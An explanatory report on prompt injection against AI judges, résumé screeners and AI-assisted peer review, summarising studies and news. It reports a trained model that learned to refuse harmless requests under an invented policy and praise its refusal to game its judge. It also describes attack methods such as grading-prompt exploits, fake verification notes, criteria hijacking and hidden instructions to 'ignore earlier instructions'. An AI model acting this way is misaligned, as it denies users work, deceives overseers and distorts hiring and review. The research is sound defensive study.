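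Seven months later, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, attacked the leaderboards themselves. They submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same irrelevant text whatever the question, and prepared it without using the benchmarks' own questions. The judge was GPT-4-1106-Preview, then a standard choice, and the null model was compared with the best real models recorded before October 2024.

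| Benchmark | Questions | Null model | Best real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% verified, 78.5% community entry |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On merit, a constant answer should win almost no comparisons. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this with constant texts that contained only self-praise or an instruction to the judge about which answer to choose. The four they show in detail won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text exploited the layout of the grading prompt, so that the judge failed to separate the submitted answer from the benchmark's own wording after it. A handmade version won 76.8% of comparisons, and an automatic search raised the win rate further.

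Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates to stop models from gaining by writing more. Because the null model's text was short, this adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

### How often current judges give way

The most recent figures come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026). Subramanian took 300 pairs of answers from two benchmarks and added text addressed to the judge after the wrong answer in each pair. The most effective text was a note claiming that someone had already verified the answer. The success rate counts only pairs that the judge had got right without the note, so it mostly excludes errors the judge would have made anyway. All the judges were told to ignore claims about grading.

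| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |
| 14 "decision models" | 0% to 49% |

The decision models are a new, cheap kind of judge that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text. Five of them resisted the attacks about as well as the large commercial models. Attacks on the other nine succeeded in 17% to 49% of cases. Accuracy was a poor predictor of vulnerability, since the most vulnerable model, Mercury-Decide, was among the most accurate.

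The note often backfired with the commercial models. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% when the wrong answers included it, apparently because the model treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. This helps when only wrong answers contain such notes, but the test doesn't show whether a good answer would lose marks for an innocent remark about having been checked.

These low rates apply to a few fixed texts. Attackers who search for text that works on a particular judge do better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open and commercial judges, and its search-based attack reached a success rate of up to 73.8%. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that short phrases could push scores to the maximum regardless of the text being assessed. The grading format may matter too, since judges in that study were much more susceptible when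 scoring single answers than when comparing two.

Planted evidence remains a bigger weakness than instructions. In another of Subramanian's tests, adding fake citations to an answer changed about 30% of every commercial judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most of their verdicts. These rates include verdicts that would have changed on a second run without any edit, so they aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. But lengthening the losing answer changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts, so chance can't explain much of the 30%.

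*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording raised the scores of incorrect mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average, and that neither a larger judge nor a warning in the prompt removed the effect. *Turning Bias into Bugs* describes a program that makes stylistic edits without changing the meaning and learns from the judge's scores which edits raise them.

### Reasoning, reference answers and panels

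There is limited evidence that reasoning models are better at noticing a trick, though writing out intermediate steps before giving a verdict should give them more chance to do so. Reasoning halved GPT-5.6's rate in Subramanian's test, but with 300 pairs that is a difference of about three verdicts.

Another remedy is to give the judge a correct answer to compare with, which makes it more accurate. In Subramanian's tests, eleven of the fourteen decision models scored 90% to 93% on a benchmark of hard questions when GPT-5.6 supplied a reference answer, about as good as the best reasoning judges. The reference also removed the preference for elaborate answers in two decision models that he checked. References are less useful when a question has many good answers. On a benchmark with many such questions, most of the decision models did worse with a reference than with a checklist of criteria.

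A judge can still accept nonsense when it has a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and an empty response, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. The judges only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted the empty responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 averaged under 1%, though on a second set of questions o1 accepted one of the empty responses 11% of the time.

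The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%. Leaving the question out of the prompt also helped considerably. Perhaps a capable judge that sees the question begins to solve it, then gives the response credit for the judge's own solution. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably help and sometimes made results worse.

Training the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders. The training covered only openings without a solution, so the result is only weak evidence of how the judges would handle other tricks. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) suggests there may be many others. Its automatic search found short, ordinary-looking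 texts that drew false approval more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54% to 72% for a list of ten compiled by hand.

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose a text fools each of three judges 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools a majority about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10). If the same answers fool all three, the rate stays at 20% and the panel costs three times as much. Asking one model repeatedly and taking the majority verdict is close to the second case, and Zhao and colleagues found that it gave no reliable protection. For attacks that contain no commands, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* recommends a committee of different models, whose disagreements can serve as a warning. But some training experiments show that answers that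 manipulate one company's model can also work on another's.

### From a bad grade to a bad model

The damage from a wrong grade depends on how the grade is used. On a leaderboard, it misleads people who are choosing a model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists giving judges unsanitised text as one of eight recurring kinds of flaw. In best-of-N selection, where a judge picks one of several candidate answers, the user gets a bad answer even though the system had written a better one, and each extra candidate makes a manipulative one more likely to appear.

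Developers have a financial incentive to use weaker judges. To choose among 16 answers, Subramanian paid about 8 cents per question using GPT-5.6 with reasoning and half a cent using the decision model Jev with a reference answer. The two were about equally accurate, but in a test where Jev had no reference answer, the injected note reversed 23% of its correct verdicts.

In training, a wrong grade changes the model being trained, and the effect accumulates. Zhao and colleagues began their study because one of their training runs had collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock opening phrases, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

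That failure was easy to see, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that was much harder to detect from the scores. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained other models to get high grades from the small judges, and had the strong judge grade the results as a check.

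The check worked when the small judges did not reason. The training judge's scores climbed to nearly the maximum of 9, while the strong judge's scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so the training was a success as judged by these scores.

The researchers then read the answers and found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had learned, without being taught, to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, signal that its answer was over and add an assessment praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Earlier trial runs had produced such manipulation, so the judge's prompt already contained rules and markers against it. Further rules aimed at this exact pattern also failed to stop it.

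The trick also worked on a judge that had not been used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 chose between pairs of answers, the model scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). A second model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, also came within a point of o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts. It had learned to add requirements to the user's question that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The model had learned through training the same kind of attack, criteria hijacking, that the ranking researchers wrote by hand.

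Not every run went this way. Models trained from two Qwen bases did much worse on Arena-Hard. When the reasoning judges had not learned from the strong judge's own reasoning, the strong judge's scores dropped, which is the usual failure. A judge trained to think like gpt-oss-120b may also acquire its weaknesses, so that the same answers fool both. Liu and colleagues did not test judges as recent as GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5. The low rates for those models come from tests with handwritten notes, which are much weaker than a thousand steps of training.

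Milder versions appear in training with rubrics, where the judge marks an answer against a list of criteria written for that question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric-based training as a standard method for tasks with no checkable answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing. The researchers regraded a set of these answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone, and the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from stricter marking in general.

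*Rubric Dropout* tests a partial remedy that hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't learn to satisfy a fixed list of criteria. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. It raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one medical benchmark and 7% on a research benchmark, and narrowed the gap between that judge and the one used in training. However, the stronger judge is still a language model, and the stronger judge failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

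## Hidden text in job applications

A job advertisement can attract hundreds of applications, which employers usually collect in an applicant tracking system. This software extracts the text of each résumé and helps recruiters sort the applications. Older systems searched the text for words from the job description, while many newer ones use a language model to assess how well each candidate meets the recruiter's criteria. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, cites a World Economic Forum figure that more than 90% of employers rank or filter applications with an automated system, not necessarily a language model.

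Applicants hid text in résumés long before language models read them. They used data injection, adding lists of skills in white letters that people would not see but software would extract. During 2025, posts on TikTok and Reddit spread a newer trick, instruction injection, in which applicants hide a request for a language model to praise them.

Recruiters often find such text by accident. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, noticed a request to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé only because he had turned all the text black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. People Matters, a human resources publication, relayed the case of Paul Lee, head of the captioning company InnoCaption, who found about 1,500 characters of hidden commands in an application for a legal and compliance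 post. In July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, the Stanford researcher Ya'el Courtney found hidden requests in several applications for a laboratory technician's job. Some of these requests included an instruction to the model not to reveal them.

### Counting the attempts

In May 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published the first large count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that took part in the research and removed names and contact details beforehand. Of these, 83,277 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from companies' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

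The researchers built two detectors. The first uses simple rules to find text that a reader could hardly see, such as text that is tiny or nearly the colour of the page. It sends only these suspicious excerpts to a language model, GPT-5, which decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The second turns every page into an image and asks GPT-5 to compare what is visible with all the text that software extracts from the file.

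Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching tool, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and model check only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés, of which about 683 (517 + 0.6 × 276) were real attempts, so its precision was 86.1%. The image comparison reached 92.7% but found fewer cases overall. Running it on the whole collection would have cost about $2,680, against $20 for the rule-based detector, so Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper one for the full count.

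The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of those from the matching tool and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, since the detector must miss some cases. But about one flag in seven is a false alarm. Among the 62,029 résumés, removing the false alarms and adding the 41 cases that only the image comparison caught gives about 724 real attempts, fewer than the 793 flags. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but a sample that small is consistent with hidden text in up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés, or roughly 1,800 more. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

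Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% contained a trick in the first half of 2025. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, reported hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. Its head of data science, Max Leaming, told Dodds that the share of all its résumés was probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup may also be counting text hidden by accident, but that probably doesn't fully explain its higher figure, because in hireEZ's data the rules picked out only about 2% of résumés before the language model removed the innocent ones.

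### A falling rate and a growing number

In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching tool's data, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, though it varied considerably from month to month.

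Zhang and colleagues' abstract nevertheless describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's announcement of the study, reports a sevenfold rise in the number of résumés with hidden text between July 2024 and November 2025. If that number grew sevenfold while the share of résumés containing hidden text fell by a third, the total number of résumés on the platform must have grown about tenfold (7 ÷ ⅔ = 10.5).

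Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump in 2024, and that applicants later became more careful as employers learned of the practice. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Services that send out hundreds of applications for one person might also have lowered the rate by adding many ordinary résumés to the platform.

Much of this behaviour has little to do with language models. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, applicants already hid text at more than half the 2024 rate. They could only have been aiming at keyword searches and similar software. Zhang and colleagues count these cases as prompt injection too, because the text is relevant to hiring and someone appears to have hidden it on purpose.

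The applicant may not always be the person who added the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some people may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Leaming suspects that recruiters and résumé-writing services sometimes add it, since recruiters can earn money from a successful application. The flagged résumés came from many industries and levels of experience. Technology had the most, mainly because it had the most applicants.

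### Mostly keywords

The hidden text contained no instruction in 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching tool and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. Most of it listed skills, but some résumés instead hid an account of work experience, a qualification or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Nobody checked whether the applicants had the listed skills, so some of the hidden claims may have been true.

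That leaves roughly 140 résumés with an instruction, or one in 1,400 of the whole collection. Most of these combined several well-known tricks, and none contained the machine-optimised strings that researchers have used against LLM judges. Instructions were more common in the matching tool's data, which is more recent. This may mean they are spreading, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

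The researchers offer two reasons why applicants might prefer keywords to instructions. Many systems first split a résumé into fields such as skills and education. An instruction may get lost at this step, while a hidden skill ends up in the field where the software looks for skills. A claim of ten years' experience can also help with almost any screening method, whereas an instruction needs a model that will follow it.

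This preference weakens detectors that look for instructions, because they can't distinguish a hidden list of skills from a visible one. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught seven and PromptGuard five. DataSentinel caught 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged almost every résumé.

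An experiment in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that applicants have not chosen the most effective method, at least against language models. The researchers paired real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and asked models to rate each candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. They then added one of four kinds of text and counted how often the rating improved. The figures for four small open models are percentages, averaged over four positions in the résumé.

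| Model | Hidden keywords | Instruction | Invented experience | False change to the job's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 14.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 22.5 | 32.5 | 46.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 17.9 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 | 52.9 |

Keywords were the least successful of the four kinds of hidden text on every model. The most successful kind claimed that the employer had relaxed the requirements. This is criteria hijacking, which also worked very well on search rankers. Some of the successes may be chance variation between runs. On GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, the average success rate across all four kinds was about 95% with minimal reasoning and 21% with a lot of reasoning.

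However, Mu and colleagues gave the whole profile to a language model. An employer whose software still counts keywords might be fooled by a list of skills but not by anything else in the table.

### Attempts without outcomes

Zhang and colleagues' figures count attempts, so they cannot show which method works in practice. The résumés came with no record of who got an interview. The researchers also chose not to test the hidden text on hireEZ's live system, where a test could have harmed real applicants and where people make the final screening decisions anyway. The 1% figure therefore does not measure how many applicants moved up a list, or how many lost a job because a recruiter found the text.

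### Ten résumés and one added sentence

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) used a simulation to measure how injected text affects rankings. The researchers wrote ten résumés from one template and asked a model to rank them for a real IT support job that required at least five years' experience. The résumés appeared in a new random order in each of 100 rounds. Each round compared a ranking of the unaltered résumés with one in which a single résumé contained an extra sentence near the top or bottom.

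They tried two sentences, neither of which added a qualification to the résumé. One only praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else whatever the résumé said. In the equal pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the mixed pool, half had ten years and half had five. The rank gain is the average number of places the candidate rose, and the success rate is the share of rounds in which the candidate rose at all.

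| Pool and candidate with the sentence | Model | Praise: rank gain | Praise: success | Instruction: rank gain | Instruction: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86% | 4.1 | 85% |
| Equal | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Mixed, ten years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 59% | 2.0 | 79% |
| Mixed, five years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 41% | 6.5 | 93% |
| Mixed, ten years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 14% | 1.0 | 49% |
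| Mixed, five years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 7% | 2.6 | 46% |

Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed the instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded strongly to both. Its results in the equal pool were close to the maximum, because the average candidate can gain only 4.5 places by coming first, and one candidate in ten is already first and can't rise.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the damage, and that stronger candidates keep higher success rates on DeepSeek-V3.2, though weaker ones can "occasionally" overtake them. Their results support this when the hidden text is praise, with more experienced candidates succeeding in 59% of rounds and less experienced ones in 41%. When the hidden text is the instruction, the less experienced candidates do better, succeeding in 93% of rounds compared with 79% for the more experienced.

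The size of the gains makes the instruction look even worse. Suppose the clean ranking correctly puts the five more experienced candidates in places 1 to 5. Their average place is then 3 and that of the others is 8, so coming first would gain them two and seven places respectively, on average. The observed gains were 2.0 and 6.5. With one added sentence, the less experienced candidate usually finished at or near the top, ahead of all or nearly all the people with twice the experience. The more experienced candidates had a lower success rate mostly because one in five of them was already first and could not move up.

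Praise had a more erratic effect on the less experienced candidates. It succeeded in 41% of rounds and raised candidates by an average of 3.0 places overall, so each success moved the candidate up about seven places on average if the other rounds made little difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have either ignored the praise or moved the candidate almost to the top.

The experiment covers one job and measures quality by years of experience. A real résumé contains much more information, which could weaken the effect of one injected sentence or give a model more ways to justify following it. Both models are also old by late 2026.

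### When many applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once, running 30 rounds for each setting. In the equal pool, the advantage shrank as more candidates had the sentence and nearly disappeared once eight or more of the ten did.

Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. Let N equal candidates apply, let k of them inject, and suppose the injectors take the top k places. Without any injection, a candidate's average place is (N + 1)/2. The injectors now share places 1 to k, so their average place is (k + 1)/2. Their average gain is the difference:

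(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

With ten candidates, a lone injector gains 4.5 places on average, close to the 4.1 to 4.2 observed on DeepSeek-V3.2. Five injectors gain 2.5 places each, eight gain one place each, and ten gain nothing, because they cannot all move up. Each honest candidate loses half a place for every injector, so the injectors' gains come entirely at the honest candidates' expense.

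The success rate fell faster than this model predicts. If eight injectors took the top eight places, more than half of them would still rank higher than in the clean ranking, but the observed rate approached zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have stopped placing all the injectors above the other applicants, perhaps because a sentence that appears in nearly every résumé no longer distinguishes anyone.

Candidates still have an incentive to cheat even when the average gain vanishes. Suppose k of the other candidates inject. An honest candidate then has an average place of (N + k + 1)/2, but would have (k + 2)/2 after joining them. The difference is (N − 1)/2 for any k, or 4.5 places when N = 10. In this simple model, each applicant always does better by injecting, and if all of them do so, the ranking returns to where it began. The observed results suggest that the incentive does weaken as more candidates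 inject, but only once many of them do.

Real applicants are far from that point. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant who uses it in a pool of ten has a 91% chance of being the only one to do so (0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91). In a pool of 500, about five résumés would contain it, still far too few to cancel each other out.

Honest candidates have less protection in the mixed pool. If all five of the less experienced candidates inject text and take the first five places, they still gain an average of five places each, and the more experienced candidates lose as many. Baxi and colleagues found that gains in this pool shrank as more members of the same group injected text, but under the instruction, the less experienced group's gains were much larger to begin with.

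### The case that it doesn't work

Many recruiters say that hidden prompts are useless. Mike Peditto, a recruiter and author, told Dodds, "I can't think of one legitimate ATS system that this would work on". He gives his reasons in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025). Very few companies paste résumés into ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good, and even if a model recommends someone, a recruiter still reads the résumé and decides. Applicant tracking systems also strip out formatting, so the recruiter may see the hidden text. Some employers rely on "knockout" questions, such as whether the applicant speaks Spanish, and hidden text can't change the answers.

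The opposing evidence consists mostly of personal stories. A psychology graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times. But she sent the second batch later, to different employers, and journalists are more likely to hear from someone whose trick seemed to work. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of adding a prompt, though at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it.

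Recruiters' experience is also selective, because they know only about the prompts they caught. If a prompt worked without anyone noticing, they would just see a good candidate. ManpowerGroup itself discovers some prompts only afterwards. Several recruiters also make narrower claims than Peditto. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist at ResumeBuilder.com, thinks a prompt can work on some systems, and Peditto himself concedes that the tricks often fool unsophisticated systems. Leaming considers the odds of success very slim now but says they were acceptable two years earlier.

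Zhang and colleagues' count doesn't include outcomes, so it can't confirm or refute the recruiters' view. It does show that arguments about commands to ChatGPT apply to only a small part of the problem. Peditto explains that modern systems look for evidence of particular skills. That is a good reason to expect a general request for praise to fail, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a hidden list of those skills. Recruiters say that hidden keywords never worked either.

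Baxi and colleagues' results contradict the strongest version of the claim. Two widely available models, given complete résumés to rank, moved a candidate up because of one sentence. Peditto could fairly reply that legitimate employers don't rank people that way. Whether they do depends on how each company has set up its software, which outsiders can rarely see.

The newest test, in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), used a screening system built with four language models and 210 constructed résumés for 14 jobs. Instructions in the résumés succeeded about 96% of the time when the system had no special controls. The rate fell below 6% when the system marked the résumé as evidence with no authority over the screening rules and stated separately who could make exceptions. Whether the recruiters are right could therefore depend on how carefully a system is built, even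 if the model is the same.

### Human review and fairness

Human review offers less protection than it seems to. Peditto describes a job with 500 applicants, of whom 50 are good and only some will get an interview. A recruiter may never reach the lower part of the list, so even one who catches every cheat at the top may miss the honest candidates they displaced. The model's explanation can also mislead the recruiter. Roy and colleagues found that successful attacks could make the decision, the assessment of qualifications and the stated reasons inconsistent with one another, sometimes without changing the decision.

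Some recruiters reject applicants they catch using hidden text, while others are more forgiving. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates. Taylor telephoned Tom Oliver, the engineer whose prompt he had found, and they had "a bit of a laugh" about it, though Oliver didn't get the job. Taylor reported that some managers see such a prompt as a sign of original thinking and others see it as deceit.

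Oliver saw nothing wrong with the trick, because he thought no human would read his application without it. Razak defended himself similarly: "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." This is a fair complaint about employers who use AI to read applications but forbid applicants to use it to write them. It justifies using ChatGPT to write a better résumé, but not hiding part of the résumé from the person who will read it. The hidden text mainly harms other applicants, who may be just as frustrated with automated screening.

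## Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks several other researchers to list its strengths and weaknesses and recommend acceptance or rejection. Submissions to this process, called peer review, have grown much faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. Some reviewers now give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes, with or without permission. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An outside detector had classed 21% of them as AI-generated.

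ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If the 21% of reviews that are AI-generated were spread randomly across papers, about 60% of papers would receive at least one (1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.61). An author who hides an instruction in a paper therefore has a fair chance of having a model read it.

### Eighteen manuscripts

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden requests for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The requests were one to three sentences long and were written in white or tiny letters.

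Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, searched for the same phrases and found one more paper. Lin sorts the 18 papers into four types in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026).

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text told the model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Drop its earlier instructions and write a favourable review |
| Accept paper | 3 | Recommend acceptance, for reasons the text supplied |
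| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention |

The outlines were the most elaborate of the hidden instructions. The model still had to write a review with the usual sections on strengths and weaknesses, but the outline specified what those strengths and weaknesses would be.

Eighteen is a minimum, and a poor guide to how common the practice was. Lin could search only for wordings he already knew. Authors could also hide text in the version they sent to a conference and leave it out of the public one, so his searches would mostly have caught careless authors. He found no cases in published papers or on four other preprint sites, which cover medicine, biology, psychology and the social sciences.

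One co-author, an associate professor at KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw their paper from the coming International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them and would draw up guidelines on AI use. A co-author at Waseda defended the practice.

### The trap defence

The Waseda professor called the hidden text "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and an instruction that normally only a machine would read could act as a check on those who do. Some reviewers do use AI. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes a review sent to the ecologist Timothée Poisot that still contained the chatbot's remark that it had improved the review's clarity and structure.

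Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author. It might, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. All 18 manuscripts instead contained instructions that favoured the author. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish three reasons for hiding a prompt: to make the model refuse to write a review, to make it leave a mark that proves its involvement, and to get a better review. Only the third fits the 2025 prompts well.

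A request for praise is also a poor way to detect AI-written reviews. An author who receives a glowing review can't tell whether a machine wrote it, and has little reason to report it. The detailed outlines might have left recognisable phrases in a review, but they would also have raised the score. The defence is weaker still at a conference that uses AI openly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper at its 2026 conference an official AI review alongside the human ones, so an author who hides a prompt there isn't catching reviewers who secretly use AI.

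Lin calls the prompts a questionable research practice rather than fraud, because he can't know what each author intended. Questionable research practices are less serious than fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The prompts in seven of the papers were worded identically, which suggests that some authors copied a trick they had seen elsewhere.

### Whether the prompts worked

Collu and colleagues tested one of the real prompts, which asked for a positive review and told the model not to mention weaknesses. They took two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, to review each one five times with the hidden text and five times without it. One paper's average rating was 8.3 out of 10 without the text and 8.7 with it, the other's was 8.0 in both cases, and every review still listed weaknesses.

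Ten attacked reviews are too few to rule out a small effect. The ratings also had little room to rise, because GPT-4o already gave excellent marks to papers that human reviewers had rejected. A reviewer who relied on it would have helped these papers even without hidden text.

Lin found that hidden prompts did not change a model's output when the user explicitly asked for criticism, yet he calls such attacks highly effective, citing a 98.6% success rate. That number seems to come from a different kind of experiment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, reports that Rao and colleagues (2025) hid instructions to include a particular random citation, and that 98.6% of AI-written reviews contained it. Adding a harmless citation is a much smaller request than changing a verdict, so the result is weak evidence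 about whether the 18 authors got better reviews.

In November 2025, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported a larger test of the real prompts in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They sampled 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, both accepted and rejected, and had five models review each one three times under ICLR's criteria. They then added one prompt of each of Lin's types, copied from the manuscripts. The table gives average ratings out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

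| Reviewing model | No hidden text | Positive review | Accept paper | Combined | Detailed outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 |

The positive-review prompt, by far the most common type in Lin's collection, had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined prompt, which only two of the 18 papers used, raised DeepSeek's ratings by 2.8 points on average, and 96% of papers gained at least two points. Whether an author's hidden text worked would have depended heavily on its wording and on which chatbot the reviewer used.

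The request to accept the paper raised GPT-5's ratings by 0.82 points, but by only 0.20 when an order to ignore earlier instructions came first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to recognise such blatant orders, and that the order made the model less likely to follow the rest of the injected text. The detailed outline, which contained no such order and looked like ordinary guidance for reviewers, raised GPT-5's ratings the most.

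### Stronger attacks and newer models

Zhou and colleagues also had a second model rewrite the hidden prompt up to three times, using the reviews as feedback. When the rewriting started from the combined prompt, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings between 9.8 and 10, and GPT-5 gave 6.99. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers recorded the highest rating from each series of attempts, which would exceed the average even if the rewriting had no effect.

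An author doesn't usually know which model a reviewer will use. Prompts refined against GPT-5 also raised the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek by more than two points, while prompts refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. Placing the prompt at the beginning, middle or end of the paper made no difference to Gemini's ratings. All these results come from a system that extracted the text from each file. A system that processes images of the pages would not detect white letters on a white background.

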